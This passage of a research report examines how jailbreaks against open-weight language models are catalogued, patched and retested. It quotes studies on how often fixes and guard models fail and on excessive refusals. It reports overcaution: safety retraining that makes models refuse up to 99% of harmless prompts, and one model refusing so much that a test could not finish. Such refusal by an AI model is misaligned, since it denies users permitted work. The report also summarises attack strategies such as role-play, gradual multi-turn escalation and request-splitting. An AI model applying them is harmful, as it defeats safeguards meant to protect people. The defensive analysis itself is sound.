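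The copy gives the jailbreak a public reference number in a catalogue that doesn't depend on one company's bounty programme. The catalogue also lists flaws in the software around a model, and an operator who runs a downloaded model through a separate program needs to know about both. Users can sort the records by several classification schemes, including their own organisations' schemes.

The original report date can get lost when AVID lists a jailbreak from 0DIN. AVID's *Database* gives 29 January 2026 as the date someone reported Eddings's jailbreak, but that is when 0DIN published it, so the jailbreak looks nearly eight months newer than it is. The problem may be widespread. Sixty-six consecutive entries in AVID's 2026 list appear to come from 0DIN, and 60 of them are dated 19 February 2026. Researchers are unlikely to have reported 60 jailbreaks on one day, so the date probably reflects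 a bulk release or import.

Another entry from that date, AVID-2026-R0067, lists 19 affected models. They include the downloadable models DeepSeek R1, Llama 3.3 and both Llama 4 models, and hosted models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. AVID reproduces 0DIN's score for each model and the setting that controlled how random its replies were. It omits the exact releases and whether 0DIN tested a downloaded copy or a hosted service. The second omission hardly matters for a hosted model, but an operator of Llama 3.3 would want to know whether a service's filter had affected the result.

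AVID's entries from garak are more precise. Dozens of them concern a single release of Moonshot's model, Kimi-K2-Instruct-0905, with a separate report for each probe. For another model, AVID lists Essential AI as the developer and Together AI as the deployer, meaning the host that ran it. Every record of a jailbreak in an open-weight model should list the developer and the host separately, because the host may be able to add a fix that the developer can't.

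AVID depends on other people's findings, so it needs them in a usable form. Early on, AVID arranged for garak to convert its results into AVID reports, which users submitted through a form. Majumdar says nearly all early contributors disliked filling out long forms. AVID now has software that imports results directly and can draft a report from a web address. That should bring in more reports, though an automated import can copy mistakes, such as a misleading date, without anyone noticing.

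### Benchmarks, reference works and the gpt-oss challenge

Other resources collect jailbreaks for research or reference instead of following individual reports. JailbreakBench and HarmBench, both from 2024, are benchmarks that let researchers compare models or methods on standard sets of tests. MITRE ATLAS is a reference work that describes how attacks on AI systems work and how to counter them.

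| Resource | Who runs it | What it stores | Public access |
|---|---|---|---|
| JailbreakBench | Academic researchers | Attacks and defences: successful prompts and code for defences | Yes, MIT licence |
| HarmBench | Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, with academic researchers | Attacks and a defence: harmful test requests, attack methods and a training method | Yes, MIT licence |
| MITRE ATLAS | MITRE, a US non-profit that does research for the government | Attacks and defences: techniques, case studies and countermeasures | Yes, Apache 2.0 licence |
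| MLCommons jailbreak benchmark | MLCommons, an industry consortium | Attacks, for grading models | Overall grades only; prompts are private |
| Promptfoo's vulnerability database | Promptfoo, a testing company that OpenAI agreed to buy in March 2026 | Attacks and defences: summaries of published research with suggested fixes | Yes, online |
| gpt-oss red-teaming challenge | OpenAI, through the competition site Kaggle | Flaws that participants found in gpt-oss-20b | Participants' reports on Kaggle |

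Anyone can repeat the tests in the older benchmarks, but their prompts have been public since 2024, so a developer can train a model to refuse those particular prompts. Passing is therefore weak evidence that the model will resist a new jailbreak. 0DIN's feed is more current, but researchers without a subscription can't use most of it to check each other's work. MLCommons keeps its prompts private, so an operator has to trust its grade.

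NVIDIA and Microsoft release both test tools and open-weight models, and by acquiring Promptfoo, OpenAI would own a catalogue of attacks on its own and its competitors' models. These companies have the money and staff to maintain such projects, but they can lose interest. The garak and PyRIT code is open, so outsiders can inspect what the tools test. AVID and MITRE are more independent, though AVID in particular relies on companies and volunteers for the findings it records.

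The gpt-oss challenge was unusual because OpenAI invited the public to attack an open-weight model and report the results openly. The company held it in August 2025, shortly after releasing the weights, offering $500,000 in prizes and promising a test set based on the findings that judges confirmed. OpenAI requires confidentiality in its bounty programme for biological risks, but anyone could already test gpt-oss at home and publish what they found.

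### Forums, chat groups and prompt collections

Many jailbreaks never enter a formal catalogue. People post them on Reddit, in Discord chat groups and on websites that collect prompts. In *"Do Anything Now"*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2024) gathered 1,405 jailbreak prompts posted in such places between December 2022 and December 2023, and grouped similar ones into 131 families. They also found that sharing had begun to move from discussion forums to prompt-collection websites, where people can find a jailbreak without joining a community.

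A small group did much of the sustained work. The study identified 28 accounts whose owners kept improving jailbreaks for more than 100 days. The five most effective prompts succeeded about 95% of the time against GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and one of them had been online for more than 240 days. Those models have since been superseded, but users of hosted models still have to revise a jailbreak whenever the developer blocks it. Someone who has downloaded a model can keep using the original version of it, so a jailbreak from an old forum post may still work.

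The formal and informal groups overlap. 0DIN and garak both run Discord channels. According to 0DIN, Leon Derczynski created garak with a team at NVIDIA. He also co-wrote *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, which draws on interviews with dozens of people who try to make language models fail. Thal writes that 0DIN based its public classification of jailbreaks on that study, so the terms in a security company's dashboard partly come from hobbyists' accounts of what they do.

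Informal sharing is quick, needs no contract and lets hobbyists credit each other. But the developer gets no advance warning, and a post may not name the exact model version or record how many attempts failed, so readers may not be able to tell whether a prompt worked once by luck. 0DIN also requires flaws to be unreported, so someone who posts a jailbreak first can't be paid for it later.

### CVE numbers and common names

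In ordinary software, a CVE number gives everyone the same name for a vulnerability. A company can use the number to search its systems for affected products, and a vendor can cite it in the release notes for a fix. Authorised organisations assign the numbers, often to flaws in their own products.

*On Managing Vulnerabilities in AI/ML Systems* explains that a CVE number can go to a vulnerability in a product or a protocol (a set of rules by which systems communicate), but not to an individual copy, a general category of weakness or a configuration mistake. Jailbreaks are hard to fit into these rules. One that exploits a particular release of Llama looks like a vulnerability in a product, but one that works on models from 19 companies and researchers looks more like a general category of weakness. The weakness at DEF CON, where the organisers had connected OLMo's guard model incorrectly,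 would probably count as a configuration mistake.

The slides do not settle whether a number should be assigned to the learning algorithm or to the trained model. For open-weight models, the trained model seems the better choice because it is a particular file with a name and version that an operator can check against an advisory. A number for the algorithm would also cover models that resist the jailbreak, and an operator would learn very little from it.

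OpenAI can assign CVE numbers for its own products, but its policy excludes jailbreaks and directs people to its other reporting channels (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI generally assigns them to flaws in software it distributes, including flaws that users must act to fix, and not to flaws on its own servers. On that reasoning, a jailbreak in gpt-oss would be a better candidate than one in ChatGPT, because OpenAI distributes the model file and operators have to replace it, but the policy excludes both.

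AVID's 2026 list suggests that jailbreaks rarely get CVE numbers. The first 58 entries, which mostly concern software for building or running AI systems, all have one. None of the 66 entries that appear to come from 0DIN has one in its title. A few of the 58 describe attacks that begin with a malicious instruction to a model. Unlike a jailbreak that only produces dangerous text, these attacks lead to something security teams already recognise as a vulnerability, such as running code on somebody's computer or overwriting a file.

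In May 2026, a flaw in 0DIN's own scanner that let an attacker run code received a CVE number. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-41512* (2026), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates its severity 9.9 out of 10 and lists the affected versions as 1.0.0 up to, but not including, 1.4.1. Anyone running the scanner can check their version and install 1.4.1, which is a clearer instruction than they usually get for fixing the jailbreaks it finds.

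Eddings's jailbreak has no CVE number, so it goes by several names. 0DIN identifies it by a long string of letters and digits, AVID calls it R0065, and the test tools use a name based on the technique. An experienced researcher can match the entries by title and date, but an operator searching for one name could easily miss the others. It is also hard to tell whether a newly reported jailbreak is an old one with slightly different wording, so researchers may repeat work and developers may count one problem several times.

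AVID could solve part of this by creating a single entry for a jailbreak that recurs across many models. It already distinguishes a report, which covers one occurrence, from a vulnerability, which covers a recurring failure. But Majumdar says AVID has stopped adding vulnerabilities for now because the community hasn't agreed on what an AI vulnerability is. Until it does, a developer that releases a more resistant model has no standard way to say which jailbreaks it resists. An operator deciding whether to switch has to test the new version or take the developer's word.

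## What a fix consists of

Developers and others can fix a jailbreak by releasing a more resistant version of the model, changing the instructions the model receives, publishing a small file that steers the existing model, editing selected weights, or supplying a guard model. A host or operator then has to install the fix.

| Fix | What changes | Who can make it | What the operator does | How an operator can avoid it |
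|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained release | Many or all of the weights | Usually the developer | Replaces the model file | Keep the old file |
| System prompt or chat template | Text around the user's message | Developer, host or operator | Edits a setting or small file | Change the text back |
| Learned prefix or adapter | A small file that works with the old weights | Anyone with the weights and a safer model to imitate | Loads the extra file | Don't load it |
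| Weight edit | Selected weights | Anyone with the weights and enough computing power | Replaces the model file | Keep the old file |
| Guard model | Nothing in the main model | Developer or a separate supplier | Runs a second model | Switch it off |

### Retrained releases

To retrain a model against a jailbreak, the developer typically repeats the refusal training with examples of the jailbreak added. The operator then replaces one file. The new version should run as fast as the old one if it is the same size, and its protection doesn't depend on a setting that someone might forget to switch on.

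Retraining is slow and expensive. Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025) write in *Patching LLMs Like Software* that providers often release major versions only once or twice a year. They estimate that retraining Llama 2 7B, a small model with 7 billion parameters, to make its text less toxic took 96 hours of processor time and 24,576 pairs of example replies. Each operator would have to download 13 GB to get the retrained model, or 130 GB for a model ten times as large.

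Retraining can also make a model refuse harmless requests. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2024) measured this on the chat version of Llama 2 7B in *Towards Comprehensive Post Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Safety Patching*. One method, which trained the model away from harmful replies, cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 24% to 12%. It also raised the refusal rate from 8% to 35% on a set of harmless prompts that sound alarming, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process. When they retrained the model three times in succession with another method, harmful replies fell to zero, but the average refusal rate on the harmless prompts rose to 99%. A developer's claim that a new version blocks a jailbreak therefore means little without the refusal rate on harmless requests.

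To document a fix properly, a developer would name the jailbreak, the release that resists it, and the dates of the report and the release. The responses already described from DeepSeek, Ai2 and OpenAI include no dated case of an open-weight developer releasing a new version to stop a reported jailbreak.

### System prompts and chat templates

The quickest fix is to change the text around the user's message. A developer can add a warning to the default system prompt or correct the chat template, a small file that puts the system prompt and conversation into the format the model learned in training. If an operator uses the wrong template, the model's refusal training may work less well. Some programs for running models keep their own copy of the template, so an operator may have to correct it there too.

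Adding a system prompt slows a model down by almost nothing, but it offers weak protection. Arif and colleagues tested a one-line instruction to respond safely. They first made three models unusually willing to comply, so that between 68% and 70% of plain harmful requests succeeded. The instruction reduced this to 28% for Llama 3 8B, 40% for Gemma 2 9B and 57% for Mistral 7B. Every jailbreak attempt succeeded with or without the instruction.

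An instruction written for a particular jailbreak can do better. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) had a language model write text to add to each user's message, and revise it until it stopped a known jailbreak without interfering with similar harmless requests. This worked fairly well using only the jailbreaks they had observed, but generating more examples improved it little.

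### A learned prefix

Arif and colleagues wanted a fix almost as easy to install as a system prompt but more effective. Their method, safety policy patching, places a short learned prefix before the user's input and leaves the model's weights unchanged.

A language model converts each word or part of a word into a vector, which in Llama 2 7B is a list of 4,096 numbers. A system prompt is converted the same way, so its vectors can only represent actual text. The learned prefix consists of 50 extra vectors, and training can set their numbers to any values. Training usually starts from the vectors for a short instruction about safe replies.

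The aim is to make the original model respond like a safer reference model. For a prompt *x* and a prefix *P*, training would ideally find the prefix that minimises the average of

KL(safer model given *x* ‖ original model given *P* and *x*)

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. Here it compares the two models' probabilities for the next word or part of a word, and it is zero when those probabilities are identical. Calculating it requires detailed access to both models, which a patch maker may not have, so Arif and colleagues approximate it in two stages that need only text from the safer model.

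1. *Imitation.* The safer model answers a set of prompts. Training adjusts the prefix until the original model is more likely to produce the same answers.
2. *Preference.* The researchers pair a safe reply from the safer model with an unsafe reply from the original. Training adjusts the prefix to favour the safe one.

For the second stage, let *p* be the original model's probability of giving a reply, and *p*₊ its probability with the prefix. Then

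*r* = log[*p*₊(safe) ÷ *p*(safe)] − log[*p*₊(unsafe) ÷ *p*(unsafe)]

loss = −log σ(0.1 × *r*)

The function σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and training minimizes the loss. If a prefix doubles the probability of the safe reply and halves that of the unsafe one, *r* is about 1.39 and the loss is about 0.63, compared with 0.69 for a prefix that has no effect. In the toxicity tests, imitation alone produced fluent text but improved safety little, while preference training alone made the model safer but damaged its writing.

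The prefix is very small:

50 × 4,096 = 204,800 numbers

204,800 ÷ 7,000,000,000 ≈ 0.00003, or 0.003%

This matches the paper's figure for the parameters added to Llama 2 7B. At four bytes per number, the prefix would take up about 0.8 MB. Arif and colleagues report a 4.7 MB file, so it probably contains other material, but it is still thousands of times smaller than the model.

The method needs only the reference model's replies, so that model can come from a different family. In one test, training a prefix for Llama 2 on replies from Aya 23, a Cohere model, reduced toxicity more than training it on replies from a safer version of Llama 2. A host could therefore make a patch without waiting for the model's developer.

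### What the prefix achieved

Arif and colleagues tested the method on toxic language, gender bias and harmful requests, using several models for each. The table gives one model's results from each domain.

| Test | Original model | With a safety instruction | With the learned prefix | Safer reference model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B: prompts that led to at least one toxic reply in 25 | 99.2% | 83.1% | 12.5% | 46.7% |
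| Llama 2 7B: sentences containing gendered words | 29% | 28% | 1% | 0% |
| Llama 3 8B: harmful requests that succeeded | 68% | 28.1% | 0% | 0% |

These large improvements took little computing. The toxicity prefix took about 1.7 hours to train and slowed Llama 2 by 2.5%. The researchers compared it with a LoRA adapter, another small add-on that inserts extra weights into the model's layers. The adapter reduced toxicity slightly more, by 73% compared with 69%, but it had about 200 times as many parameters and slowed the model by 24%. An operator can often avoid most of this slowdown by merging the adapter into the main weights.

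The toxicity results varied between experiments. With its prefix, Llama 2 still gave a toxic reply to 12.5% of prompts in the main test, but to 43% in a later test of combined patches, which also took 25 replies to each prompt. With the prefix, Llama 3 8B gave a toxic reply to 46%. General knowledge hardly changed in either Llama model, but Aya 23's score on a broad exam fell from 49% to 44%.

The perfect score on harmful requests calls for caution. Arif and colleagues did not check whether the patched models also refused harmless requests, and a model that refused everything would have scored just as well. The patched and reference models also had identical fluency scores to four decimal places, possibly because both gave the same stock refusal each time. The researchers used Llama Guard 3, Meta's guard model, both to choose training examples and to judge the results, so they could have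 missed any kind of harm it fails to recognise.

The researchers also tried three classes of jailbreak on 100 harmful requests. All of the attacks worked on the unpatched models and none worked on the patched ones, but the automated attack had only five attempts at each request, and another attack was a simplified version of a stronger method. The researchers acknowledge that it is still an open question whether the patch would hold against stronger adaptive attacks. Those attacks are the most important test for an open-weight model, because anyone who has both the weights and the prefix can experiment against the patched model for as long as they like.

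The experiments used only models from 2023 and 2024 with at most 13 billion parameters, and the jailbreak tests did not include attacks spread over a long conversation.

Fixing several problems is also difficult. Arif and colleagues trained a prefix on toxicity, then on bias, then on harmful requests. After this training, the model responded safely to 94% of harmful requests, but toxic replies had returned for 85% of the toxicity prompts. Placing separate prefixes one after another raised that figure to 93%, and averaging their numbers failed in all three domains. A developer who published a new patch for every jailbreak could therefore undo earlier ones, and would need to retest them all each time.

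Operators need software that accepts vectors as well as text, but they don't have to replace the model file. They can remove the prefix as easily as they add it if it causes trouble, so it is a convenient fix for a business like the furniture shop.

### Editing the weights

SafePatching, a method Zhao and colleagues published in 2024, changes the model itself and is meant to both block more jailbreaks and reduce wrongful refusals. It uses two altered copies of the model, one less willing to give harmful answers and the other more permissive. Subtracting the original weights from each copy's weights gives two sets of changes, *S* for safety and *O* for over-refusal.

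Adding both sets in full would create conflicts, so the researchers keep only a fraction *p* of each. They make this selection mostly at random, but favour weights that matter for one aim and not the other. If *S* and *O* now stand for the changes they kept, then

new weights = original weights + (α*S* + β*O*) ÷ *p*

Dividing by *p* compensates for the discarded changes. Raising α blocks more jailbreaks but causes more wrongful refusals, and raising β does the opposite.

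The table shows this trade-off for Llama 2 7B Chat. SafeDecoding and ROSE are competing methods that change how the software chooses each word of a reply without changing the weights.

| Version | Jailbreaks that succeeded | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 24.0% | 8.0% |
| SafeDecoding | 2.0% | 80.8% |
| ROSE | 1.0% | 43.2% |
| Safety changes only | 11.3% | 10.7% |
| SafePatching | 7.3% | 3.3% |

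ROSE blocked the most jailbreaks, but it also refused two in five harmless questions of this kind, which a shop would probably not want from its chatbot. SafePatching was the only version in the table that improved on the original in both respects, and it did not reduce the model's general ability. But it let through several times as many jailbreaks as ROSE, which might be unacceptable where a single answer could do serious harm.

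Zhao and colleagues also tested requests that weren't in the training data, and 7.5% succeeded. These requests used the same four jailbreak methods, so the result doesn't show how the edited model would handle a new method. The models had at most 8 billion parameters and are now old.

The operator installs the edited model like any other new version. The edit needs no extra software and should not slow the model down.

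### Guard models

A guard model only labels messages as safe or unsafe, and the operator's software handles the unsafe ones. Meta, Google, Alibaba, IBM, NVIDIA and OpenAI have all published open guard models.

How much a guard slows responses depends on its size and what it checks. Many guards have fewer than 10 billion parameters, so they add little delay when the main model is much larger. Peng and colleagues note that checking only the user's message lets the main model's reply appear as it is written. Checking the reply as well can catch harmful output the first check missed, but the user may have to wait.

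Some guards also require the operator to decide what counts as harmful. *AprielGuard* (2025) points out that OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard has no default policy, so the furniture shop would have to write one. The shop could then block requests that have nothing to do with furniture, but without safety expertise it could easily leave gaps in the policy.

Benchmark scores are a poor guide for choosing a guard model. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) compared ten guards on public test prompts and on new ones. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B did very well on the public prompts, but its accuracy fell 57.2 percentage points on the new ones. Accuracy fell only 6.5 points for IBM's Granite Guardian 3.2 5B and 9.9 for Meta's Llama Guard 3 1B, although both were less accurate overall. Qwen3Guard may have trained on the public prompts or similar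 ones, so operators should test a guard on prompts its developer has not seen.

The study also found that Granite Guardian and one of NVIDIA's guards sometimes wrote harmful material instead of classifying it. An operator can reduce this risk by using only the guard's label and never showing its text to users.

Cisco also tested gpt-oss-safeguard, but as a chatbot instead of a filter. It compared the two safeguard models with the ordinary gpt-oss models of the same sizes, using single messages and longer conversations.

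| Model | Attacks that succeeded in one message | Attacks that succeeded over a conversation |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 7.2% | 61.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 12.3% | 78.6% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 14.2% | 79.6% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 17.6% | 91.8% |

The guard versions were easier to jailbreak than the ordinary models, which is a good reason not to use them as chatbots. OpenAI also advises against that use. The test doesn't show how well they screen another model's messages. Cisco tested the models without filters or other outside protection, and it expects attacks to succeed less often in a properly defended application. Cisco also sells a competing product, AI Defense, which it recommends in the same post.

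Jailbreaks succeed much more often over a conversation than in a single message, so a prefix, edit or guard that blocks a jailbreak in one message may miss the same request when an attacker builds up to it gradually.

### Training a guard on a few examples

A guard is only useful against a new jailbreak if someone updates it. In 2024, Peng and colleagues proposed a way to do this quickly, called rapid response. Their results support Barton-Cooper and Gleave's argument that developers can fix jailbreaks.

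The researchers took six known jailbreak strategies and showed the defence only one successful example of each. A language model then wrote up to 1,000 variations on each strategy, applying it to different harmful requests. The researchers retrained Llama Guard 2 on these variations and on harmless messages. They tested the updated guard in front of GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B.

Attack success fell by 99.6% for the strategies in the examples and by 93.6% for unseen altered versions. When retrained without the variations, the guard let through about 12% of all attacks, compared with 1.3% with the full set. Filters that matched text patterns also worked well on the original strategies but were much weaker against altered ones.

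The guard blocked only slightly more harmless messages than before, but the researchers had adjusted its threshold to keep the refusal rate steady and had trained it on harmless messages from the same collection they used for testing. A shop's real customers might write quite differently, so the guard could wrongly block a larger share of their messages.

Rapid response depends on someone finding the jailbreak soon after attackers start using it. An open-weight developer can't monitor users' conversations for new jailbreaks, so it has to rely on reports, public posts and catalogues such as 0DIN's. Peng and colleagues add that the method suits cases where each failure does limited harm. If one reply could help someone build a weapon, a fix that arrives the next day may be too late.

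### What followed rapid response

Later researchers have tried to automate more of the process. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) treats unfamiliar messages as possible jailbreaks and keeps training on them. It typically reached its best defence against a new attack after two rounds of adjustment, compared with four for Llama Guard. *DARWIN* (2026) trains a guard against an automated attacker that also keeps improving, and reports that the guard caught an average of 95% of harmful material on nine tests. That figure doesn't account for harmless messages the guard wrongly blocked. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) regularly searches for new jailbreak datasets and research papers and adds them to its reference material, so it doesn't have to wait for an attack on its own users before updating.

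*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard sold by the Chinese security company Sangfor, where some of the researchers work. Sangfor built the guard on a small, 1.7-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen3 and put the first version into service on 30 March 2026.

When Sangfor's staff confirm that a new kind of jailbreak or harmful content has got past the guard, they collect at least 30 examples. Language models use these to write about 4,000 training examples, half of them harmful and half harmless. The system keeps every example that the current guard gets wrong or is unsure about, along with some easier ones. It then makes a new guard by training the original Qwen3 model on the examples kept from every round so far. The new version goes into service if it passes a test on the new threat and has not become much worse on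 earlier ones.

This takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of staff time, compared with 40 to 90 hours when staff did the work themselves. Between April and June 2026, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. The exception was an attack in a language for which the models could not write good training examples. These are Sangfor's own figures, and it counted a threat as dealt with if the updated guard passed Sangfor's tests, so attackers may still have found ways around the guard.

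Starting from the original model each time seems to avoid the forgetting that affected the learned prefixes. After six rounds, the guard still scored above 95 out of 100 on each of the six threats that Ming and colleagues examined in detail. Missing a threat or blocking a harmless message lowers the score.

The updates also reduced wrongful refusals. The first version of the guard blocked 67% of harmless role-play messages because they resembled a jailbreak technique. After training on paired harmful and harmless examples, the guard blocked fewer than 2% of them and still caught 98% of the harmful ones. This is encouraging because many fixes in the other studies blocked more attacks but also refused more harmless requests. However, Sangfor has only shown this result for single messages and brief exchanges.

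Ming and colleagues also compared Sangfor's guard with open ones. It scored 97 on jailbreaks disguised in mathematical notation, compared with 78 for Qwen3Guard-8B, 52 for Llama Guard 3 and 32 for Google's ShieldGemma 9B. The comparison favours Sangfor, because it chose threats that had got past the guard's first version, which scored 58, and then trained on examples of them. The result is better evidence for regular updates than for Sangfor's guard in particular.

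Sangfor's record includes the dates missing from open-weight developers' accounts, but it covers a separate filter rather than a developer's repair of its own model. An open-weight developer could use much of the same method, because the training steps require examples of the jailbreak, not access to anyone's private copy.

Installation would be harder, though, because the furniture shop would have to download each updated guard and check that it didn't block ordinary customers, whereas Sangfor deploys each new version itself. With a new version every few days, a small business would probably do better to use a host that handles the updates.

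## Checking whether known jailbreaks still work

Operators who install a fix need to check that it works on their own copy. They cannot do this by reading the model's weights, as a programmer could by reading corrected code, so they have to try the jailbreak again. They need to try it many times, because a model may refuse a request nine times and answer it on the tenth. "Patched" therefore means that the jailbreak failed a certain number of times under certain conditions.

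### How many failed attempts are enough

Suppose each attempt at a jailbreak succeeds with probability *p*, and no attempt affects the next. One attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*, and *k* attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ, so

chance of at least one success in *k* attempts = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

Now suppose an operator tries the jailbreak 100 times on a repaired model and it never works. The true *p* may be zero, or it may just be small. A common convention is to find the value of *p* at which such a clean result would occur only 5% of the time:

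(1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 0.03

The test therefore can't rule out a success rate of about 3%. At that rate, someone who makes 50 attempts has a 78% chance of succeeding at least once. The 3% is an upper limit, not an estimate, but an operator who has only this test's results can't assume a lower rate.

| Attempts, all failed | Highest plausible *p* | Chance of a success in 50 attempts at that *p* |
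|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | Over 99.9% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 99% |
| 100 | 3% | 78% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 5% |

A hosted service can suspend an account that sends the same forbidden request thousands of times, but someone with a private copy of the model can leave a program repeating the request overnight. A jailbreak success rate of 0.1% therefore gives much less protection when the model runs privately.

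The tester also needs to know how often the jailbreak worked before the fix. If it worked only 3% of the time on the old version and the fix changed nothing, 50 attempts on the new version would still have a 22% chance of all failing.

### Judges, settings and repeated attempts

Testers usually have another language model judge the replies, and its mistakes alter the result. If the judge misses one success in five, 100 apparent failures allow a *p* of up to about 3.7% instead of 3%. If it wrongly counts 2% of refusals as successes, it will report about two successes in 100 attempts on a model that refused every time. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) carried out five of its attacks by hand because its automated judges did not always share its definition of success.

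The result also depends on the sampling settings, especially temperature, which controls how random a model's replies are. At temperature 0 the software always picks the most likely next word, so sending the same prompt 100 times produces nearly identical replies, and the tester learns little more than from sending it once. Cisco used this setting when it tested DeepSeek R1 in early 2025, because it makes results repeatable, and jailbroke the model on every request it tried. If the jailbreaks had failed at temperature 0, the result would have been less informative, since an operator may run the model at a higher temperature, where less likely replies appear. An attacker with a private copy can choose whichever setting works best.

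The formula also assumes that *p* is the same for every attempt. Suppose a jailbreak always works on three requests in a hundred and never on the rest. The average success rate is 3%, but 50 attempts at one of the other 97 requests would all fail, while a single attempt at one of the three would succeed. Testers therefore need to vary the requests as well as repeat them. Attackers also learn from each refusal and change their wording, so they can succeed more often than the formula predicts.

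CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, studied agent hijacking, in which malicious text in an email or document redirects an AI agent. It also concluded that testing an attack over several attempts may give more realistic results.

### Cisco's study of eight models

*Death by a Thousand Prompts* (Chang, Conley and colleagues, 2025) measured how often jailbreaks and related attacks succeeded against eight open-weight models. The researchers, who work for Cisco, sent each model 1,024 messages drawn at random from the company's private collection, with no follow-up messages.

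The longer attacks combined 96 harmful aims with five strategies, including role-play, gradual escalation and splitting a request into innocent-looking parts. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old OpenAI model, wrote the attacker's messages, adapting each one to the previous reply. It also judged whether the attack had achieved its aim. Conversations averaged five to ten turns. The paper reports 499 conversations "across all models", but 96 aims and five strategies already make 480 combinations, so 499 is probably the number for each model.

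| Model | Success with one message | Success over a conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 2 | 21.97% | 92.78% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 16.70% | 87.02% |
| Qwen3 32B | 12.70% | 86.18% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 18.07% | 79.65% |
| Phi-4 | 6.35% | 54.20% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 7.42% | 48.36% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 6.35% | 39.66% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 15.33% | 25.86% |

Attacks succeeded more often against every model when spread over a conversation. Chang and colleagues describe the increase as twofold to tenfold, but in their table it ranges from 1.7 times for Gemma to 8.5 times for Phi-4.

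Some of the increase may come from having more chances. If each turn were an independent attempt at the average single-message success rate of 13.11%, seven turns would produce at least one success 63% of the time, close to Cisco's conversation average of 64.21%. The match is partly luck, because the same calculation predicts 69% for Gemma and 61% for Qwen3, whose measured rates were 26% and 86%. The strategies and models also matter, but the success rate for a seven-message conversation is not directly comparable with the rate for a single message.

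Chang and colleagues attribute the differences between models mainly to developers' priorities. They credit Google's attention to safety for Gemma's low rate, and say that Meta and Mistral leave more of the protection to whoever deploys the model. They inferred this from the developers' documents and did not test it. Gemma's low rate may also be due to its size. The Gemma model has 1 billion parameters, compared with 20 billion for the gpt-oss model, 32 billion for Qwen3 and 70 billion for Llama. A very small model may lose track of an elaborate conversation or fail to produce anything harmful enough to count. Gemma's single-message rate was also above average, which would be surprising if its safety training were unusually strong. Chang and colleagues leave it to later research to compare different sizes of model within one family.

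Cisco has a commercial interest in these results. It ran the tests with part of its AI Defense product, and the paper's abstract says the findings are meant to inform readers of "the value of professional AI security solutions". Outsiders can't repeat the single-message tests exactly because the prompts are private. Cisco's 6.35% success rate for gpt-oss-20b does have some outside support. OpenAI reported that the model refused 96% to 98% of jailbreak attempts in OpenAI's own tests, which implies a somewhat lower success rate of 2% to 4%.

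The study is more useful for choosing a model than for checking a patch. The researchers sent each message once and suggest repeating messages three or five times in future work. They also sent each model only 21 of what they call complex jailbreaks, so a model that resisted all 21 might still comply 13% of the time. All eight models are now more than a year old.

### Models that give way and models that never refused

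A jailbreak can only succeed if the model would otherwise have refused the request. Testers therefore need to send each request first without the jailbreak and then with it. If they skip the first step, they can't tell a model with weak defences from one with no defences against that kind of request.

In September 2025, CAISI reported that DeepSeek's R1-0528 answered 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with an average of 8% for four American models. Those four included the open-weight gpt-oss, so the contrast was not simply between open and closed models. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* gives ranges of 95% to 100% for DeepSeek and 5% to 12% for the American models in tests with public jailbreaks. CAISI evaluated Chinese models because a government plan required it to, and the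 US Commerce Secretary used the results to argue against relying on foreign AI.

These rates are far above the 18% that Cisco found for single messages to DeepSeek V3.1. Cisco averaged the results of many attacks, including ones that rarely work, whereas CAISI's rates are for a well-known technique. An attacker has no reason to use a jailbreak that rarely works, so CAISI's approach gives a better idea of the danger.

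CAISI has not tested jailbreaks in every evaluation. Its reports on Kimi K2 Thinking (December 2025) and DeepSeek V4 Pro (May 2026) cover the models' capabilities but give no jailbreak results. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (July 2026) found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out simulated attacks. The two institutes did not report using a jailbreak, so the model seems not to have refused in the first place.

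For *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI wrote 30 requests for help with cyberattacks, each with an openly malicious purpose, and tried 30 public jailbreaks to find the most effective one for each model it evaluated. GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests even with the best jailbreak. The jailbreak often made its answers less detailed, so CAISI counted relevant details as well as compliance. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 potentially more resistant than the other Chinese open-weight models in the evaluation, including DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6.

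But when CAISI gave GLM-5.2 ten tasks that involved building working exploits but had no openly malicious purpose, it never refused. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did. The cyber test had only 30 requests, so even if the model had refused every one, the true success rate of attacks could still have been nearly 10%. An attacker could also try all 30 jailbreaks on the same request, which would probably work more often than using the best one alone.

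The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, drawing on a TechCrunch report, says that GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks set by SaferAI, a non-profit, in offensive hacking and in biology with both peaceful and harmful uses. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the cyber test on it. This seems to contradict CAISI's result, but SaferAI was comparing the models' abilities, and its tasks may have been more like CAISI's exploit-building tasks than CAISI's openly malicious questions.

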